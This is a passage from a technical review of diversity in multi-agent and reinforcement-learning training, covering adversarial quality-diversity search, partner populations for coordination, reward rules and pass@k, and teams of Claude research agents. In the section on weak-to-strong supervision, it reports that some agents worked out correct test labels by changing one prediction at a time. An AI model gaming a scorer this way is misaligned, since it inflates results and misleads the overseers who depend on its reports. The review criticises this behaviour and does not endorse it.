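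It also doesn't directly test Sutskever's conjecture, which concerned agents that can see their rivals' work. Programs in different runs did not interact, and within a run a new program had to beat its predecessors but did not have to differ from them.

### The most robust solution or all the good ones

Self-play of this kind is used to find a player that does well against every opponent. Someone testing a security system may instead want a list of every attack that works, including those that work against only one defence. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* and study methods for producing such a list.

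The standard method, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution in each. A grid for Core War might have one axis for how much memory a program touches and another for how many processes it starts. A new program competes only with the current holder of its own cell, so a mediocre bomber survives even when every copier is stronger. Kumar and colleagues used this grid within each round of their contests. When they replaced it with a single cell, the search found weaker programs. Variety was a means of finding one winner, and only that winner faced later programs.

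Keeping variety on both sides of a contest is harder, because behaviour depends on the opponent. In a game of cat and mouse, for example, a cat that always runs straight at the mouse will trace many different paths if the mice are varied. Similarly, a cat may score highly because it is good or because the mouse is slow. The method that Anne and colleagues build on alternates between the sides, collecting varied cats against a fixed set of mice, then fixing some of those cats and collecting varied mice against them.

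They improve the choice of which opponents to hold fixed by running a tournament and ranking the existing cats by how hard each candidate mouse finds them to escape. Two mice with the same ranking pose much the same challenge, even if one is faster, so the method picks mice whose rankings differ, which test different abilities, and takes the best of each type. In Pong, cat-and-mouse and a pursuit game with several players on each side, choosing opponents by tournament results led to better and more varied solutions than choosing them by their movements. The same idea could help with the co-trained attackers of the previous section, where counting tactics did not show whether different attacks exposed different weaknesses.

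### Partners with private conventions

In cooperative games, training with varied partners matters because a pair that trains together may settle on a convention that other pairs don't share. Suppose two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. If two pairs each settle on a landmark independently and at random, agents from different pairs have a one in four chance of meeting. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a new partner without practice.

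One remedy is to train an agent, the cooperator, with a population of partners that have settled on different conventions. Fictitious co-play creates this population by training several self-play pairs from different random starts. It also keeps copies from earlier in their training, so that the cooperator trains with partners of varying skill. If eight pairs each choose one of four landmarks at random, any given landmark has a 90% chance of being chosen at least once. But pairs with different random starts may still all settle on whichever convention is easiest to learn.

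Maximum-entropy population training encourages variety by averaging the partners' action probabilities in each situation and adding a reward for the entropy of that average. If four partners each always go to a different landmark, the average has 2 bits of entropy, although each partner has zero on its own. The average also has 2 bits if all four partners choose among the landmarks at random, but training with them teaches the cooperator nothing about conventions. The reward for meeting discourages random choices, but developers have to balance the two rewards. Another method, CoMeDi, adds partners that score badly with those already in the population, which favours incompatible conventions.

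### PopGen

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods can mistake differences in movement for differences in strategy. Two cooks who take different routes around a kitchen may both just be carrying onions. PopGen therefore starts with written descriptions of possible partners. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes more descriptions than it needs, selects the best, and writes a program to play each one. It then judges from screenshots of play whether the program fits the description, and a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, suggests corrections.

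The measure of diversity is the average distance between the K descriptions,

D = average over pairs of √(2(1 − cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between the lists of numbers that represent two descriptions' meanings. Identical descriptions have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones about 1.41. Diversity is not part of the cooperator's own reward. The cooperator, a conventional reinforcement-learning agent, learns to maximise

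(1/K) Σ J(π, πₖ),

where J is the expected shared reward when policy π plays with partner πₖ. In practice training gives it more games with the partners it does worst with, much as AlphaStar's league did with opponents.

Teiletche and colleagues tested the cooperators with scripted partners that no language model had seen. The cooperators trained with PopGen had the highest average reward in all four games. Their lead was clear in foraging and hunting, but in the landmark game and in Overcooked, where two cooks make soup, PopGen's error bars overlapped with CoMeDi's. The table gives each cooperator's average reward with its worst partner over five training runs.

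| Training partners | Landmarks | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play pairs | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

PopGen's Overcooked figure is less reliable than it looks because its standard deviation is 44.6. If no run scored below zero, at most two of the five runs can have beaten the average. CoMeDi's figure of 11.2 varied by only 0.5.

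How the cooks divided their work shows why variety helped. The self-play and fictitious co-play populations consisted mostly of partners that fetched onions. Cooperators trained with these partners had never needed to fetch onions themselves, and did not when a new partner left the job to them. The PopGen cooperator spread its work almost evenly over four jobs, taking whichever ones its partner neglected.

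Another experiment varied diversity more directly by training cooperators in Overcooked with pools of eight partners, of which one to eight were distinct and the rest were copies. With one or two distinct partners, the cooperator's reward with its worst new partner was close to zero in every run. With three or more, it rose sharply, reaching an average of 39 at best. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average reward across all new partners by 34%, and adding more increased it only slightly further. The amount of training was the same throughout, so longer training cannot explain the gain.

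The diversity score measures how much the partners' descriptions differ rather than how differently they play. On average, the programs matched their descriptions in only 66% of test games, so two partners with different descriptions may play alike. Partners trained on rewards that a language model wrote from the same descriptions did worse, matching in 43% of games. The tests included no human partners, who may play less consistently than programs do.

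### Rotating teammates without a clear gain

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, question whether a cooperator needs varied partners. In their game, observers spot moving targets and drones chase them. In one group, each agent had its own policy, and the agents learnt together with a standard method. In another, every role had three policies that learnt by different algorithms, and one was picked at random for each training episode. Both groups then played with a teammate trained by a fourth algorithm.

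The agents with rotating teammates averaged 174.5 points (standard deviation 180.3), and the standard agents averaged 129.4 (standard deviation 153.7). LeRoy and Kolb concluded that the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that ordinary teammates already provide some variety because those teammates keep changing as they learn. Rotation took three times as much training in total.

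However, overlapping standard deviations are not a test of significance, because they measure how much single episodes vary, while the uncertainty of an average shrinks as episodes accumulate. With these figures, a 45-point gap would reach the usual 5% threshold with about 106 independent episodes per group. Even then, many episodes with one trained team would not show how much results vary between training runs. The results are consistent with either a substantial benefit from rotation or none.

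The rotating teammates may also have behaved more alike than their different algorithms suggest. They learnt together, so all three policies for a role could have settled on the same convention. PopGen's partners, by contrast, are fixed and follow different descriptions. A drone that chases whatever target it can see may also need little agreement with its observer, so it would have few conventions to learn from varied partners.

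## Reward rules that make it pay to differ

Two agents have to split up to guard two landmarks, but they gain nothing by splitting up if they must meet at one. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out which scoring rules favour a team whose members act differently. Similar reasoning applies to a language model that makes several attempts at a problem, and to agents that compete for a prize.

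### Dividing effort between tasks

Suppose N agents share M tasks. Each agent has one unit of effort, and rᵢⱼ is the part that agent i spends on task j. An inner rule T turns the efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer rule U combines the task scores into a single reward for the team:

R = U( T(a₁), …, T(a_M) ),

where aⱼ lists every agent's effort on task j. Both rules treat all agents and all tasks alike, and extra effort never lowers the reward.

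In a homogeneous team, every agent must divide its effort in the same way. In a heterogeneous team, each agent may choose its own division. If R_hom and R_het are the best rewards that the two teams can reach, the heterogeneity gain is

ΔR = R_het − R_hom.

The gain cannot be negative, because the members of a heterogeneous team are free to act alike.

In a simple example, two agents divide their effort between two tasks. Each task's score is the highest effort either agent puts into it, and the team's score is the lower of the two task scores. Searching two buildings works roughly like this, because one good searcher per building is enough but both buildings matter. If each agent specializes in a different task, both tasks score 1, and so does the team. Identical agents do best by splitting their effort evenly, which gives the team a score of ½, so the gain from specializing is ½. If each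 task's score is instead the average effort, specialists also score ½ on each task, and the gain is zero.

### When uneven effort scores higher

The general result depends on whether a rule rewards uneven effort. One list of numbers majorizes another if both have the same total and, for every k, the k largest numbers in the first list add up to at least as much as the k largest in the second. For example, (1, 0) majorizes (½, ½). A function f is Schur-convex if f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever x majorizes y, so making a list more uneven never lowers f. It is Schur-concave if the inequality is reversed. The sum of squares is Schur-convex and equals 1 for (1, 0) and ½ for (½, ½). The sum of square roots is Schur-concave and equals 1 for (1, 0) and about 1.41 for (½, ½).

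Amir and colleagues prove three main theorems for effort that agents can divide freely:

- If T is strictly Schur-convex and U rises with every task score, then ΔR > 0, unless the best homogeneous plans all put everyone's whole effort into one task.
- If T is Schur-concave, then ΔR = 0.
- If the task scores always add up to the same total, a task that nobody works on scores zero, no score is negative, and U is strictly Schur-convex, then ΔR = 0.

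The first proof starts from the best homogeneous plan and redistributes the effort in whole units as far as possible, keeping the total on each task fixed. Some agents then work on only one task, and the efforts on each task become more uneven, so a Schur-convex T gives a higher score. The second proof evens out the efforts in any plan without lowering its score.

To see why the exception in the first theorem matters, suppose T adds the squares of the efforts and U adds the task scores. Two agents who both put all their effort into the first task earn 1 + 1 = 2. Two specialists, who each put all their effort into a different task, also earn 2, so specialising gains nothing. If U instead adds the square roots of the task scores, identical agents earn at most √2, or about 1.41, while specialists still earn 2, because U now penalises neglecting a task.

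Often only the total effort on a task counts. In the Colonel Blotto game, for example, commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and two commanders who each send half an army to a battlefield do as well there as one who sends a whole army. Agents then gain nothing by differing, however many battlefields there are.

The conclusions of these theorems change when agents cannot divide their effort. If two agents must each choose one of two tasks, identical agents will always choose the same task and leave the other undone. When a task's score is the agents' average effort on it and the team's score is its lowest task score, identical agents earn 0 and specialists earn ½. Under the same rules, differing brings no gain when effort is divisible.

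### Navigation, tag and football

To measure the gain in practice, Amir and colleagues trained one team in which each agent had its own neural network and another in which all the agents shared one, then subtracted the second team's reward from the first's. They used a one-step game in which each task's score was the best effort by any agent, and the team's reward was its lowest task score. With two agents and two tasks, the measured gain was 0.504, against a predicted 0.5. With four agents and four tasks, it was 0.69, against a predicted 0.75.

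They then tried three games that unfold over time. In the navigation game, an agent's effort towards a goal depended on its distance from that goal. In tag, two chasers pursued two escapees, and a chaser's effort on an escapee was 1 if it had caught that escapee and 0 otherwise. In football, the two tasks were attending to the ball and attending to an opponent, but the agents also earned separate rewards for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the opponent away from it.

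| Task score | Team score | Navigation | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Worst task | 0.21 | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| Best effort | Average task | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| Average effort | Worst task | 0.01 | 1.68 | – |
| Average effort | Average task | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Least effort | Worst task | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The games use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The theory predicts a gain in the first two rows for every game, and in the third row only for tag, where effort is all or nothing. The results match these predictions, but the 0.36 in tag has a standard deviation of 1.44 over nine runs, so the true average could easily be zero.

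Some reward rules produced negative values for the gain, which by definition cannot be negative. These values reflect incomplete training. When the navigation reward required both agents to go to the same goal, agents with separate networks took longer to converge on one than agents with a shared network did.

Agents that share a network can still behave differently. In the navigation game, agents with a shared network at first headed for the midpoint between the two goals. When Amir and colleagues gave them sensors that detected other agents nearby, they began to split up, and the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensors' range grew. Copies of one language model could likewise take different roles if they have different instructions or can see each other's work. The theory requires different behaviour, which one set of weights can produce if the inputs differ.

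The researchers also built Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), a program that searches for rewards that favour variety. It trains both kinds of team, measures the gain and adjusts the environment to increase it. This requires a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the environment would affect the reward.

In the navigation game, HetGPS controlled one number for each rule. In one version, this number was t, and each rule was an average that weighted each value x in proportion to exp(tx). The result is the plain average at t = 0, approaches the highest value when t is large and positive, and approaches the lowest when t is large and negative. For two agents and two tasks, an inner t of 2 guarantees a gain of at least 0.38 out of a possible 0.5 if the outer t is not positive. Starting from plain averages, HetGPS moved the inner rule towards best effort and the outer rule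 towards worst task. It did the same in three runs that started from the opposite settings. This is more a check on the theory than a discovery, because HetGPS could choose only among rules that the theory had already ranked. The theory also covers only what the best possible teams could earn, and Amir and colleagues leave open whether learning agents will find those strategies.

### Several attempts at one problem

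A language model that attempts a problem several times resembles a team whose members share one policy and cannot see each other. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches works on each problem. Approach A works on 60% of problems and B on the rest, and the model cannot tell in advance which kind it faces. If it uses A with probability p, then

pass@1 = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)

pass@2 = 1 − 0.6(1 − p)² − 0.4p².

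Always using A gives the best pass@1, 60%, but a second attempt then adds nothing. Pass@2 peaks at 76% when p = 0.6, although pass@1 falls to 52%. Two coordinated attempts, one with each approach, always succeed. With eight independent attempts, the best policy uses A about 51% of the time and succeeds on 99.6% of problems. Independent sampling can therefore make up for a lack of coordination, but it takes more attempts.

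Under a reward based on pass@k, a second approach helps only when it solves problems that the first fails on, so the reward does nothing to preserve an alternative that succeeds on exactly the same problems as the preferred one.

On a single problem with success rate s, a small rise in s raises pass@k by

k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. For k = 8, the multiplier is 3.8 when the model succeeds 10% of the time and less than a millionth when it succeeds 90% of the time. So training for pass@k shifts the weight from easy problems to hard ones, as the method of Chen and colleagues did. It preserves variety indirectly, by keeping approaches that hard problems need.

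The model uses the same weights for every problem, so the shift towards hard ones can also make single attempts worse. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this happens when pass@k training emphasizes problems whose updates interfere with the rest.

### Crediting an attempt for what it adds

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues for such training on the grounds that users typically ask a model several times and look for a good answer, so rewarding each attempt separately doesn't match how they use it. Walder and Karkhanis developed a way to train for pass@k with any k up to the number of attempts sampled in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025).

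The method considers every set of k attempts. In each set, it credits an attempt with the amount by which it raises the set's best score, then averages these credits over all the sets. Suppose the model makes four attempts and k is 2, so there are six pairs. If only one attempt succeeds, it raises the best score from 0 to 1 in each of its three pairs, and its credit is 3/6. If two succeed, each is the only success in two pairs, and its credit is 2/6. If all four succeed, no attempt gets credit. A success earns less credit when other attempts succeed too, whether or not they used the same approach.

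Walder and Karkhanis tested this on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, two small open models from 2024, sampling 16 attempts per problem. The tests were mathematics, programming and an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles require inferring a rule from example grids. For comparison, they trained models with an entropy bonus and reported the best of several bonus sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 16, averaged over three runs.

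| Test and model | Standard | Trained for k = 8 | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 20.9 / 44.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 | 48.5 / 58.2 |
| Programming, Gemma | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 | 35.9 / 65.3 |
| Programming, Llama | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 | 63.9 / 74.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1, Gemma | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 | 4.0 / 8.9 |
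| ARC-AGI-1, Llama | 3.3 / 8.0 | 29.7 / 43.1 | 8.0 / 14.7 |

In mathematics and programming, training for k = 8 lowered scores with one attempt by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised scores with 16 attempts by 5 to 11 points. The entropy bonus lowered single-attempt scores about as much and raised 16-attempt scores less. In another experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model did better than the standard model with several attempts and no worse with a single attempt.

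On ARC-AGI-1 there was no trade-off, because standard training stalled. The standard Gemma model solved 12% of its training puzzles at least once during training, compared with 84% for the model trained for k = 8. Walder and Karkhanis think the new method explored better. The models trained for larger k had higher entropy on mathematics problems, but nobody counted their strategies, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from new approaches.

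Researchers disagree about how best to assign credit. The method just described never gives an attempt negative credit. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that that method's formulas can overestimate advantages, and proposes a version whose expected advantage is zero. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simpler procedure that divides the attempts into groups of k, scores each group as a whole and compares the groups the way GRPO compares single attempts.

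### Rewarding a set for being varied

Pass@k is a set-level reward, meaning that it scores several attempts together. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict definition, under which a reward is set-level only if no way of scoring attempts one at a time would give the same average for every policy. The highest reward among four attempts meets this definition, but their average reward does not, because maximising it is the same as maximising the reward of one attempt.

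Their own reward multiplies the average success of a set of attempts by a diversity score between 0 and 1. If four attempts all succeed in the same way and the diversity score is 0, the set earns nothing. If two of four very different attempts succeed and the diversity score is 1, the set earns ½. Unlike pass@k, this reward favours a second working strategy even on problems that the first already solves.

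Every attempt in a set shares the same advantage, so training also reinforces the failures in a varied set. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because an unusual failure may lead towards a new strategy. But it can also reinforce attempts that are merely strange, and the effect depends heavily on how the diversity score is defined. Hamid and colleagues report higher success rates and better pass@k on small grid-world games and on tests of algorithmic creativity. *SPIRAL* (2026) separates good attempts from bad ones more finely, by crediting each attempt with the average value of all the sets it belongs to. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes it as unclear whether entropy bonuses make language models explore different high-level strategies, and favours set-level training for that purpose.

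### Full prizes and split prizes

The two-approach example can also test Sutskever's conjecture that competing agents will try to be different. Suppose a second agent can see that the first has chosen A. The table gives the second agent's expected prize under three rules.

| Rule | Second agent uses A | Second agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Every success earns a full prize | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Successful agents split one prize | 0.3 | 0.4 |
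| Only a sole success earns a prize | 0 | 0.4 |

If each agent earns the full prize for every problem it solves, the second agent copies the first agent's strategy, A, and together they solve 60% of problems. Seeing the first agent's work gives the second no reason to differ. If agents that solve the same problem split the prize, the second does better with strategy B, the first has no reason to switch from A, and together they solve every problem. A race for one prize has the same effect on average, because two equally fast agents using A would each win half the time that A works.

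Competition therefore favours different strategies only if agents get less reward for duplicate successes. Standard GRPO doesn't reduce the reward for duplicates. Even splitting the reward among the agents that succeed may not be enough. Suppose strategy A solves 70% of problems, strategy B solves the other 30%, and one agent already uses A. A second agent would average 0.35 with A and 0.3 with B, so it would still copy the first. If two agents already used A, a third would average only 0.23 with A, so it would choose B.

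The result also changes if the agents must choose at the same time and follow the same policy. With a split prize, the equilibrium is for each to use A 80% of the time. A and B then earn the same average reward, and at least one agent succeeds on 72% of problems. That is better than the 60% from always using A, but below the 76% from the best shared policy, which uses A 60% of the time. The equilibrium falls short because an agent that chooses A sometimes takes half the prize from a rival that would have succeeded anyway, which increases its own reward without helping the pair solve more problems.

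If an agent earns a prize only when it solves a problem that the other did not, its own interest matches the pair's, and the equilibrium moves to exactly 60%. Walder and Karkhanis's credit rule works the same way, since an attempt earns credit only in sets where no other attempt succeeds.

Two agents with separate policies could do even better. The split-prize game resembles Chicken, where the pairs trained by Garcia Segura and colleagues settled into opposite roles. Similar training might lead one agent to specialise in A and the other in B, though each would then have only one strategy.

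### Competition between users of AI

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, proves general versions of these results. In his model, several people use AI tools to produce content, and each possible output has a value d. If C people produce the same output, each receives

d / Cᵞ.

When several players produce the same output, each gets its full value at γ = 0, and they split the value at γ = 1. As γ grows without limit, only unique outputs earn anything. Users of the same tool can make its outputs more or less varied, but they cannot change how it ranks them.

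Raghavan proves that equilibrium behaviour becomes more varied as the number of players or γ rises, but is never more varied than would be best for the group. For example, when players split prizes worth 0.6 and 0.4, their choices approach a 60:40 division as the number of players grows, while the best policy for the group approaches 50:50. Even so, the group always gets at least half the best possible total value.

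Raghavan tested the predictions with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a given category that starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Six small open models played 25 rounds in which players who gave the same answer split the prize. Players could choose the temperature, and higher temperatures also led to more mistakes. Where he found an equilibrium, its temperature rose with the number of players and never exceeded the temperature that was best for the group. He calculated these equilibria from sampled answers and did not train the models, so the experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning would reach them.

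Competition also changed which model was best. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. But with enough players Phi scored higher, because at higher temperatures it produced many different valid answers, while many of Llama's additional answers were invalid. When players in groups of up to 15 could choose between the two models, most players in the larger groups chose Phi.

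Changing the prompt made less difference than changing the model. Raghavan tried 33 combinations of prompt and temperature for each model, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. The ranking of answers varied so little within each model that a standard clustering program grouped the results perfectly by model, for all six models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts can increase diversity, but these results suggest that a prompt may spread a model's answers more evenly without changing which ones it favours.

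Raghavan found a similar pattern when players chose among four image generators to match a target app icon and only the closest image won. Players did not all choose the generator that was best on average, and the images became more varied as more players joined.

He concludes that AI is unlikely to keep making content more uniform in competitive markets. This conclusion assumes that buyers pay less for duplicates, which is not always true. In his example, teachers who use AI to write homework problems lose nothing if other teachers set similar ones. They have a reason to write different problems only once some teachers post solutions online, where other teachers' students can copy them.

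## Nine Claude agents researching one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on one research problem. The copies could read each other's findings. Players in Raghavan's word game had to split the prize if they gave the same answer, but this team had no such rule. When the copies chose their own approaches, they soon settled on the same few. A second team, whose members each started in a different direction, stayed more varied and scored higher.

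### The problem and its score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with only a less capable one as its teacher. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Here the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher was a small open model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

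PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the performance of a student trained on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace, where it could propose methods, write code and train models. It posted findings to a shared forum, saved code in a shared store, and could submit predictions for scoring, with no limit on submissions.

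### With and without a starting direction

In the directed team, each agent's prompt suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to consider weighting some training examples more than others. The undirected team also had nine agents but no separate directions.

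The directed team reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic says the undirected team achieved almost triple the human result, which would be a little under 0.69.

To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step they calculated the entropy of the families across the agents still working. Suppose seven agents are using self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions, and the other two are each using a different method. The entropy is

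H = −(7/9) log₂(7/9) − 2 × (1/9) log₂(1/9) ≈ 0.99 bits,

about the same as for an even split between two methods. If all nine agents used different families, it would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as its agents concentrated on self-training and a few other families, while the directed team avoided this collapse.

The maximum possible entropy also falls as agents finish, to 2.32 bits when five remain, the smallest number the researchers plotted. Entropy can therefore drop late in a run even if every remaining agent is doing something different.

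Variety was useful here because quite different methods worked. One, with a PGR of 0.93, found a pattern inside the student model that separated better answers from worse ones. It used this pattern to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust, then improved the student by trying small random changes. Another reached 0.68 by training first on the examples the teacher was most confident about. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail, so they might not have chosen them in advance.

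The scores are probably too high. Agents had unlimited submissions, so they could keep whichever version happened to do well on the test set, and some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time. Both teams had the same opportunities to exploit the scoring, so this casts more doubt on the 0.97 than on the comparison between the teams. The best method carried over to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and partly to programming, with 0.47. But another leading method gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

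The agents made much slower progress with more detailed directions. In development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, as the undirected agents did, and many ideas that sounded good did not work. A vague direction left an agent free to change its plan after a bad result.

### Seeing each other's work

Sutskever expected that an agent would look for a different approach if it saw a rival pursuing one. The undirected agents could see each other's work, but they converged. This counts against the idea that visibility alone is enough to make agents diversify, but it does not test the effect of competition.

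The agents' scoring did not penalise duplication, so, as in the full-prize version of the two-approach example, an agent had no reason to avoid a method another agent was already using. The agents were also collaborators, and the researchers had asked them to share findings. Because the researchers did not train the agents in this setting, Claude's weights stayed fixed. Its behaviour could change only in response to what it read, and no reward could gradually make it more or less inclined to copy.

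It is unclear whether sharing caused the convergence. Nine copies of one model with the same prompt may well start with the same idea before any of them opens the forum. Researchers would need to run undirected teams with and without the forum to separate the two explanations.

They would also need several teams of each kind, because this experiment had only one of each. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their entropy figures by resampling individual agents, which treats the agents as independent. But the agents were reading each other's findings and reusing each other's code. One influential early post could have sent a whole team towards self-training, and another team of the same kind might have seen a different one.

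### Discussion groups that write proposals

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran many more groups of agents. In most of their experiments, agents based on the open model DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic in AI research for several rounds and then wrote one research proposal. Each setting produced 1,000 proposals, from 50 independent discussions on each of 20 topics. The main measure of diversity was the Vendi score, the effective number of different proposals, which matched expert judgments in 87% of comparisons.

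Larger groups added little variety. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the average Vendi score for a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen, Tong and colleagues emphasise the fall in the score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, which is misleading because a discussion produces one proposal however many agents take part. The score per agent would have fallen to 0.44 even if variety had not changed.

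The effect of hierarchy depends on the measure. In some groups, a senior "leader" gave each of two collaborators a part of the topic to explore. These groups scored 2.29 for variety within a topic, compared with 3.09 for groups of senior researchers without a leader, and a gap remained at three sampling temperatures. The collaborators mostly stayed within the leader's framing. About 61% of the leader-led discussions included replies that opened with agreement, such as "Building on", and fewer than 1% included any that opened with disagreement. Without a leader, agents told that they were senior researchers produced slightly more variety than agents told that they were juniors, so seniority alone does not explain the result.

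However, when the researchers pooled all 20 topics, the leader-led groups scored 6.9 and the groups without roles 5.6. The pooled score also counts differences between topics, so the score within a topic is a better guide to how many approaches the agents find to one problem. (Another table in the paper implies a within-topic score of only 1.66 for the groups without roles, which would reverse that comparison too.)

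Assigning directions adds variety only if the directions come from a varied source. Each leader gave its two collaborators different tasks, but if the same model leads all 50 discussions, it may assign much the same tasks every time. Claude's pool of ready-made ideas had a similar problem.

The paper also compares agents that could read the whole conversation from the start with agents that wrote their first contributions without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the average Vendi score within a topic.

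| Agents | Full history | Blind first round |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers (DeepSeek-V3) | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| First-year PhD students (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| Experts from different fields (GPT-5.1) | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Chen, Tong and colleagues recommend blind writing because it made discussions more varied at the start. With GPT-5.1, it also beat their standard discussion format, which scored 1.66. But the final proposals were at least as varied when agents saw everything, and for the senior researchers this was true on all 20 topics.

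The Vendi score compares proposals from separate discussions, so this result does not mean that reading a colleague's idea leads an agent to choose a different one. Agents who share everything may agree closely with each other, while separate groups agree on different things. Anthropic's entropy measure compared agents within one team, so the two results could both be right.

Mixing models increased variety more clearly. When each group of "PhD students" had one agent from DeepSeek-V3, one from GPT-4o and one from Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose from 2.75 to 3.40, with gains on 19 of the 20 topics. The same kind of group showed no gain in a smaller test with five topics and half as many discussions per topic.

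### Whether assigned directions last

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested starting directions again with more teams. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked together to reduce one fault in a small open model, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Four other agents first wrote a survey of the published research. The five then proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours, sharing their results through a forum and a leaderboard.

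Most teams converged without any assigned directions. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute this to the dominant literature, so the convergence was partly due to an influence that existed before the agents had any results to share.

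The test of starting directions used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. Seven teams received no outside idea, seven received one idea written by a human researcher, and in another seven each of the five agents received a different human idea. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured entropy over eleven consecutive proposals at a time.

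Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams that shared one idea started at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value if ten of eleven methods belonged to one family. The different ideas did not improve the score either. The teams without human ideas finished highest on average, though the differences could be due to chance.

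This result is more reliable than the April one because it rests on seven teams of each type instead of one, but it covers only one problem. The instructions also differed. The August agents received complete proposals, which they had to implement faithfully before they could switch to a method that clearly worked better. Teams could therefore easily lose their starting variety once one method led the leaderboard. The April agents received only a vague direction, so they had no finished method to compare with the others and discard.

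Convergence may also have done less harm in August. If the approach that comes to mind first is among the best, a team loses little by settling on it. The agents responded to evidence. On jailbreaks, they switched from imitation training to preference training once preference training scored better. Across the ten faults, the average team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. Most teams then narrowed to one mechanism, but those working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

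Hiding the agents' results from each other might preserve variety, but it could also slow them down. On sycophancy, one team closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score within 150 methods with the forum, and another closed 17.1% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference. The comparison measured only scores, so it does not show whether the agents without a forum stayed more varied.

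### Instructions and incentives

In both Anthropic experiments, any variety beyond what the agents chose for themselves came from instructions. Neither experiment rewarded an agent for differing from its teammates. With instructions, someone has to think of useful directions in advance, and the agents have to keep following them after other approaches start to look better. A reward for differing would influence every new choice, because an agent would continue to receive less reward for copying.

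Two additional runs in the August study used a novelty rule. An agent could train a method only if a judge model rated it surprising enough, given the published research. An agent lost a turn if its proposal was rejected. The rule raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, without lowering the score that the agents were optimising. In separate tests of the models' behaviour, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The rule compared methods with the literature and not with each other, so a whole team could satisfy it by adopting the same unusual method.

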